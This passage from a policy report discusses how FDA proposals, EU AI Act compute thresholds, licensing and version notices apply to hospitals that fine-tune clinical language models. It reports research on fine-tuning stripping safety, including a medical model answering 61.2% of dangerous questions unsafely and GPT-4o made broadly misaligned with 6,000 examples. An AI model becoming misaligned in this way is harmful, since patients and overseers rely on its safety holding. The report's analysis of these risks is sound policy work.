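Developers usually publish a model card or a longer system card, which describes how they tested a model and how it performed. Those results apply only to the weights they released. In the comparison by Li and colleagues described earlier, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of dangerous medical questions, while a medical model built from the same weights did so for 61.2%. A hospital that installed the medical model but relied on the 1.6% figure would greatly underestimate how often the model gives unsafe answers to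 such questions.

Clinical products often pass through several organisations before they reach patients. The developer's model card describes the base model and the manufacturer's labelling describes the authorised assistant, but the hospital may have no document for the version its patients use. Anyone who looks up the assistant's safety record will find the first two documents and can easily mistake them for evidence about the hospital's version.

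Developers could make their model cards more useful by reporting how well a model's safety survives fine-tuning. They could fine-tune the model on a few standard sets of harmless data, at several learning rates, and publish the safety scores from before and after. A hospital choosing between two base models could then prefer the one whose scores fell less. It would still have to test its own fine-tuned version, because the loss of safety depends heavily on the training data.

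### The FDA's questions about foundation models

The FDA's discussion paper of 18 August 2026 is its fullest statement so far on devices built on other companies' models. The 30-page paper contains 26 questions and has no legal effect. The FDA says it is neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether its ideas would need new legal powers.

The agency's history suggests a long wait. According to Covington, it published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later. In the meantime, it made policy through individual decisions. The first change control plans appeared in 2020, well before Congress authorised them. Its decisions on the first devices that use a language model to give advice could also set policy, including what a manufacturer must do about customers who retrain the model.

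The FDA proposes to evaluate the finished device as people will use it, "and not the foundation model standing alone" (quoted by Innolitics). So if 20 companies build on one model, each has to look for the same faults without being able to see how the developer trained it.

In Question 24, the FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and assess changes that the model's developer makes. The fingerprint check described earlier works only if the manufacturer runs the model itself, because a manufacturer using a hosted model can only send it messages and study the replies. Innolitics proposed its nightly tests partly to detect when a cloud company changes a model without notice. The law firm Katten points out in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* that manufacturers may have to monitor the foundation model as well as their own.

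### Confidential master files

The FDA also suggests a way for developers to give it information without becoming manufacturers. A Foundation Model Device Master File would work as follows:

1. The developer voluntarily sends the FDA a confidential file about its model.
2. A device manufacturer that builds on the model gets the developer's permission to refer to the file.
3. The FDA's reviewers read the file when they assess the manufacturer's application. The manufacturer doesn't need to see it.
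4. The manufacturer still has to show that its own device is safe and effective, because the file doesn't authorise the model for any medical use.

According to Hall Render, a master file might cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care, its results for different groups of patients and its guardrails, and could include commitments to announce updates. The FDA already accepts master files for other device components. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares the idea to a system for drugs, in which a company that makes gel capsules can tell the agency what is in them without telling the drug company that buys them.

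The comparison also shows why the idea works less well for fine-tuned models. A capsule stays the same after the drug company fills it, but a customer can change a model's weights in an afternoon, and the file would then describe the original model rather than the one the hospital uses.

A hospital would also have trouble using the file. If it relies on the practitioner exemption, it doesn't submit an application that could cite the file. The contents are also confidential, so the hospital couldn't read about the model's known failures before deciding what to test. A public summary of those failures would help the hospital more than the full file would help the FDA.

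Developers might not take part. Innolitics reports that the FDA acknowledges their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file worthwhile. Innolitics thinks developers could use openness to attract medical customers. That seems plausible for a company that sells medical models, but less so for one that earns almost all its money elsewhere.

### Comments from physicians, industry and hospitals

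The FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, published by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce represents device makers, health systems and foundation model providers, so its letter partly reflects the developers' interests. The Chamber supports grading risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm an error could do. But it opposes turning those grades into a new classification system or imposing much heavier duties because of small differences between products. It also objects to treating a product as riskier just because patients use it. It considers a tool that gives a patient something to discuss at the next appointment safer than one that recommends changing a dose today.

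The Chamber's most relevant point for fine-tuning is that it prefers tests of specific clinical tasks to a broad assessment of "competency", which it thinks would suggest human-like ability. Its examples include recognising when to escalate, so this approach could catch the loss of that ability in the hospital's model. But narrow tests work best when the tester knows which behaviour might have changed, and fine-tuning often damages behaviour that nobody expected to change. A fine-tuned model therefore needs some broad tests too, whether or not the FDA calls them assessments of "competency".

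The American Medical Association (AMA) asked for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. Its own policy, in *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians*, calls on organisations that develop or deploy health AI, including foundation models, to manage risks in proportion to the system's intended use and potential harm. A hospital that fine-tunes a model both develops and deploys it, so it couldn't leave all of the risk management to the vendor.

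Hospitals have mostly argued as buyers. In *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the American Hospital Association responded to the FDA's earlier consultation on monitoring by asking for risk-based standards that vendors and developers would have to meet after deployment. Provider groups took the same position in their later lobbying on generative AI, described above.

The dispute over whether the FDA needs new powers began before the discussion paper. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that the device industry's association AdvaMed thought the FDA's existing powers were enough, while the American College of Radiology wanted new pathways. Customer fine-tuning gives each side an argument, because the existing definition of a remanufacturer probably covers a hospital that significantly changes an authorised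 device, but no existing pathway suits a hospital that retrains a general-purpose model twice a year.

It is unclear whether any of the 500 comments deals with customer fine-tuning in detail. The FDA didn't list customers among the sources of change, so a commenter would have had to raise the subject unprompted. Hospitals have little reason to volunteer for new duties, and developers have little reason to draw attention to how easily customers can undo their safety work.

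### The AI Act's duties for model developers

The EU regulates general-purpose models directly, whatever their purpose. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required the provider of such a model, normally its developer, to

- keep technical documentation that the AI Office and national authorities can request;
- give companies that build on the model information about its capabilities and limitations;
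- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Providers that release models under genuinely free and open-source licences are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

The second duty is the most useful for a hospital. The information must help companies that build AI systems meet their own obligations under the Act. It must include the model's architecture, number of weights, licence, acceptable uses and training data, but it need not include any test of clinical safety, such as how often the model misses a blood clot.

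The Act sets stricter duties for models with systemic risk, and it presumes that risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Systemic risks are large in scale, such as help with weapons or loss of control over AI. If a model stopped escalating cases at one hospital, that wouldn't normally count as a systemic risk, even if the hospital had tuned one of these models.

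### The one-third threshold

A customer that modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the modification must use more than one third of the computing power that went into training the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, so the customer would document its own training data but not the original developer's.

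The hospital's case is easy to calculate. Training takes about six operations per weight per token. For a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, that makes

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

This is above 10²³ operations, the level at which the guidelines generally treat a language model as general-purpose, and about one-fourteenth of the level for systemic risk. The hospital trained on 150 million tokens, which took 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. The last row of the table assumes one pass through 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each.

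| Training | Operations | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Threshold for a new provider | 2.4 × 10²³ | 1/3 |
| The hospital's fine-tuning | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1/100,000 |
| 6,000 examples, one pass | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1/5,000,000 |

The hospital would need 5 trillion tokens, or 10 billion messages with their replies, to reach the threshold in one pass. At 2,000 messages a day, collecting them would take about 13,700 years. If a customer doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model, which is common with hosted models, the guidelines set the threshold at one third of 10²³ operations instead. The hospital's run is below that threshold too, by a factor of about 4,600.

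#### Why compute doesn't predict behaviour

The formula multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens. It leaves out the tokens' content and how far each step moves the weights, both of which matter greatly for safety.

Experiments described earlier support this. Shi and colleagues nearly doubled the share of safe replies by changing only the data mix, with roughly the same compute. Schreiber and Goldstein removed most of GPT-4o's misalignment by lowering the learning rate, without using fewer examples. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned with only 6,000 examples. A run of that length on the 8-billion-parameter model would take about one five-millionth of the original compute.

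A small adjustment during fine-tuning can be enough to change whether a model tends to write safe or unsafe replies, because its original training has already given it the ability to write both.

#### The case for a simple number

A compute threshold still has advantages. A customer can tell before training starts whether it will become a provider, using a simple calculation and with no dispute about test methods. The threshold also limits the number of providers. People have published huge numbers of fine-tuned models, many of them hobby projects, and if each one made its author a provider, the AI Office would receive a huge number of documents about models that hardly anyone uses.

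The threshold also suits the duties it triggers. These mostly concern documentation, copyright and training data, and a customer that adds a hundred-thousandth of the original training has little to document. For clinical systems, the AI Act relies on separate high-risk rules, under which a hospital can become the provider of the system without being the provider of the model. The danger is that a hospital below the threshold will assume its changes are too small to matter and not ask whether the high-risk rules or device law apply.

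#### A behavioural test instead

An alternative is to test what the model does. The FDA is considering one version of this, re-benchmarking, for devices. Extending it to general-purpose models requires a test that doesn't depend on one product's purpose. Innolitics sees signs that the FDA would accept shared benchmarks in place of a separate test for every company. A customer could run such a benchmark before and after fine-tuning, and a drop in score beyond a fixed margin would trigger a fuller review.

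A common exam would measure what harms patients, but it has drawbacks that measuring compute doesn't. Someone has to write the exam, keep it secret and decide how large a drop in score matters. Customers would find out where they stand only after paying for the training. The exam would also miss problems that appear only in one hospital's messages, such as misreading a local abbreviation for chest pain.

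Regulators can use both kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is good enough for deciding who must give documentation to the AI Office. For a model in clinical use, a behavioural test after every change to the weights is the better trigger.

### Licensing models like clinicians

The most ambitious proposal would treat clinical AI like a junior doctor, with exams, supervised practice and regular licence renewal. According to Innolitics, the articles the FDA cites on the subject include a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (JAMA, 2026). The FDA has borrowed the idea of assessing competence but hasn't proposed a licence.

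The argument for licensing is based on how doctors are assessed. Examiners test a sample of their knowledge and judgement, and supervisors watch how they work, but nobody tests them on every case they might meet. A model that accepts any question can't be tested on every case either, so a licence for a field of practice might suit it better than authorisation for one narrow use.

The comparison with licensing doctors has limits even before anyone fine-tunes the model. *Should FDA Require Clinical Licensure* (2026) quotes an expert, McCoy, on the "fragile frontier" of these models, which can do extremely well on one test and fail badly on another. A doctor who passes a hard cardiology exam can almost certainly recognise a heart attack, but examiners can't assume the same of a model, so AI would need its own exams. McCoy expects safeguards to accumulate piecemeal, some through malpractice lawsuits.

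In *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, the AMA opposes giving AI a physician's licence. Physicians have a professional interest in this position, but they also have a good argument for it. A medical board can discipline a doctor, who has a career to lose. If it withdrew a model's licence, the penalty would fall on the company, which device law can already punish.

Fine-tuning also makes models harder to license than doctors. A doctor's licence can safely last for years because a course in letter-writing doesn't make the doctor forget how to recognise a blood clot. A model might forget after an afternoon's training. If its licence lapsed whenever the weights changed, licensing would amount to requiring revalidation after every change. But if the licence stayed valid, 40 hospitals could run 40 different fine-tuned versions when only the original model had been examined.

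### Risk management beyond the declared purpose

Device law normally works forwards, from the purpose a manufacturer declares to the risks of that purpose. In *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), Daria Onitiu, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford argue for wider risk management, in which regulators also work backwards from the risks that arise in clinical use to the model and the choices behind it.

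For the message assistant, an investigator would start with the missed blood clot and ask which reply caused it, whether the authorised version would have given the same reply, and which of the three organisations that trained the weights had introduced the fault. Each organisation would then have to deal with its own part. The developer might strengthen the base model's safety training, the manufacturer might add a filter, and the hospital might correct its data.

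This approach suits fine-tuned models well because it extends across companies. But the investigator would need every earlier version of the weights and access to each organisation's tests, and a developer outside device law has no duty to cooperate. Even where the AI Act gives a hospital a right to technical help, the developer can exclude that right by clearly ruling out high-risk use. The proposal would therefore need new legal duties, or contracts that few hospitals could negotiate alone.

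### Version notices

Requiring developers to announce changes is a much more modest option and probably the easiest to adopt. ISO 13485 already calls for manufacturers to seek such notices from suppliers, and the FDA's ideas for master files include them. Innolitics advises manufacturers to negotiate now for pinned model versions and notice of changes.

A useful notice would include the date of the change, whether it affects the weights or only the surrounding software, and safety results for both versions. The old version should stay available long enough for customers to test the new one. Medical customers would need about six months, because retraining and testing could take two or three months and an FDA review at least as long. If developers object that keeping old models running ties up expensive processors, they could charge for the extra months, and a manufacturer should prefer that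 cost to an unreviewed release.

These notices go only from the developer to its customers. Customer fine-tuning would also require notices from customers to the developer, preferably the automatic alerts suggested earlier, which the device's software would send with the date, the base version and the test results.

### Duties on fine-tuning services

A company that runs customers' training is well placed to test the results because it has both the original and the tuned model. OpenAI already runs automated safety tests on models that customers tune through its service. These tests mainly check for misuse, so a model that answers politely but omits a warning could pass them.

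A legal duty could go further by requiring the service, when a customer declares a clinical use, to run both versions on a standard set of medical messages and give the customer the results before releasing the tuned model. This would take little computing. Answering takes about two operations per parameter per token, so running 1,000 messages of 500 tokens through the 8-billion-parameter model takes 8 × 10¹⁵ operations, about one nine-hundredth of the hospital's training run.

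Grading is harder because no service would pay clinicians to read every customer's results. An automated grader with a 9% error rate would easily detect a rise in unsafe answers from 1.6% to 61.2%, but it could miss a fall in escalation from 98% to 95%. The service's test would therefore screen out the worst versions, but the hospital would still need its own test to detect smaller declines in performance.

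The strongest objection is that the duty would cover only hosted training. If it made the hosted service slow or expensive, hospitals could download weights and train them without any outside check. A light, automatic test is less likely to make them switch than a full review. For hospitals that still prefer downloaded weights, the developer could publish a practice version of the test with the model, which their data scientists could run with a single command before and after training.
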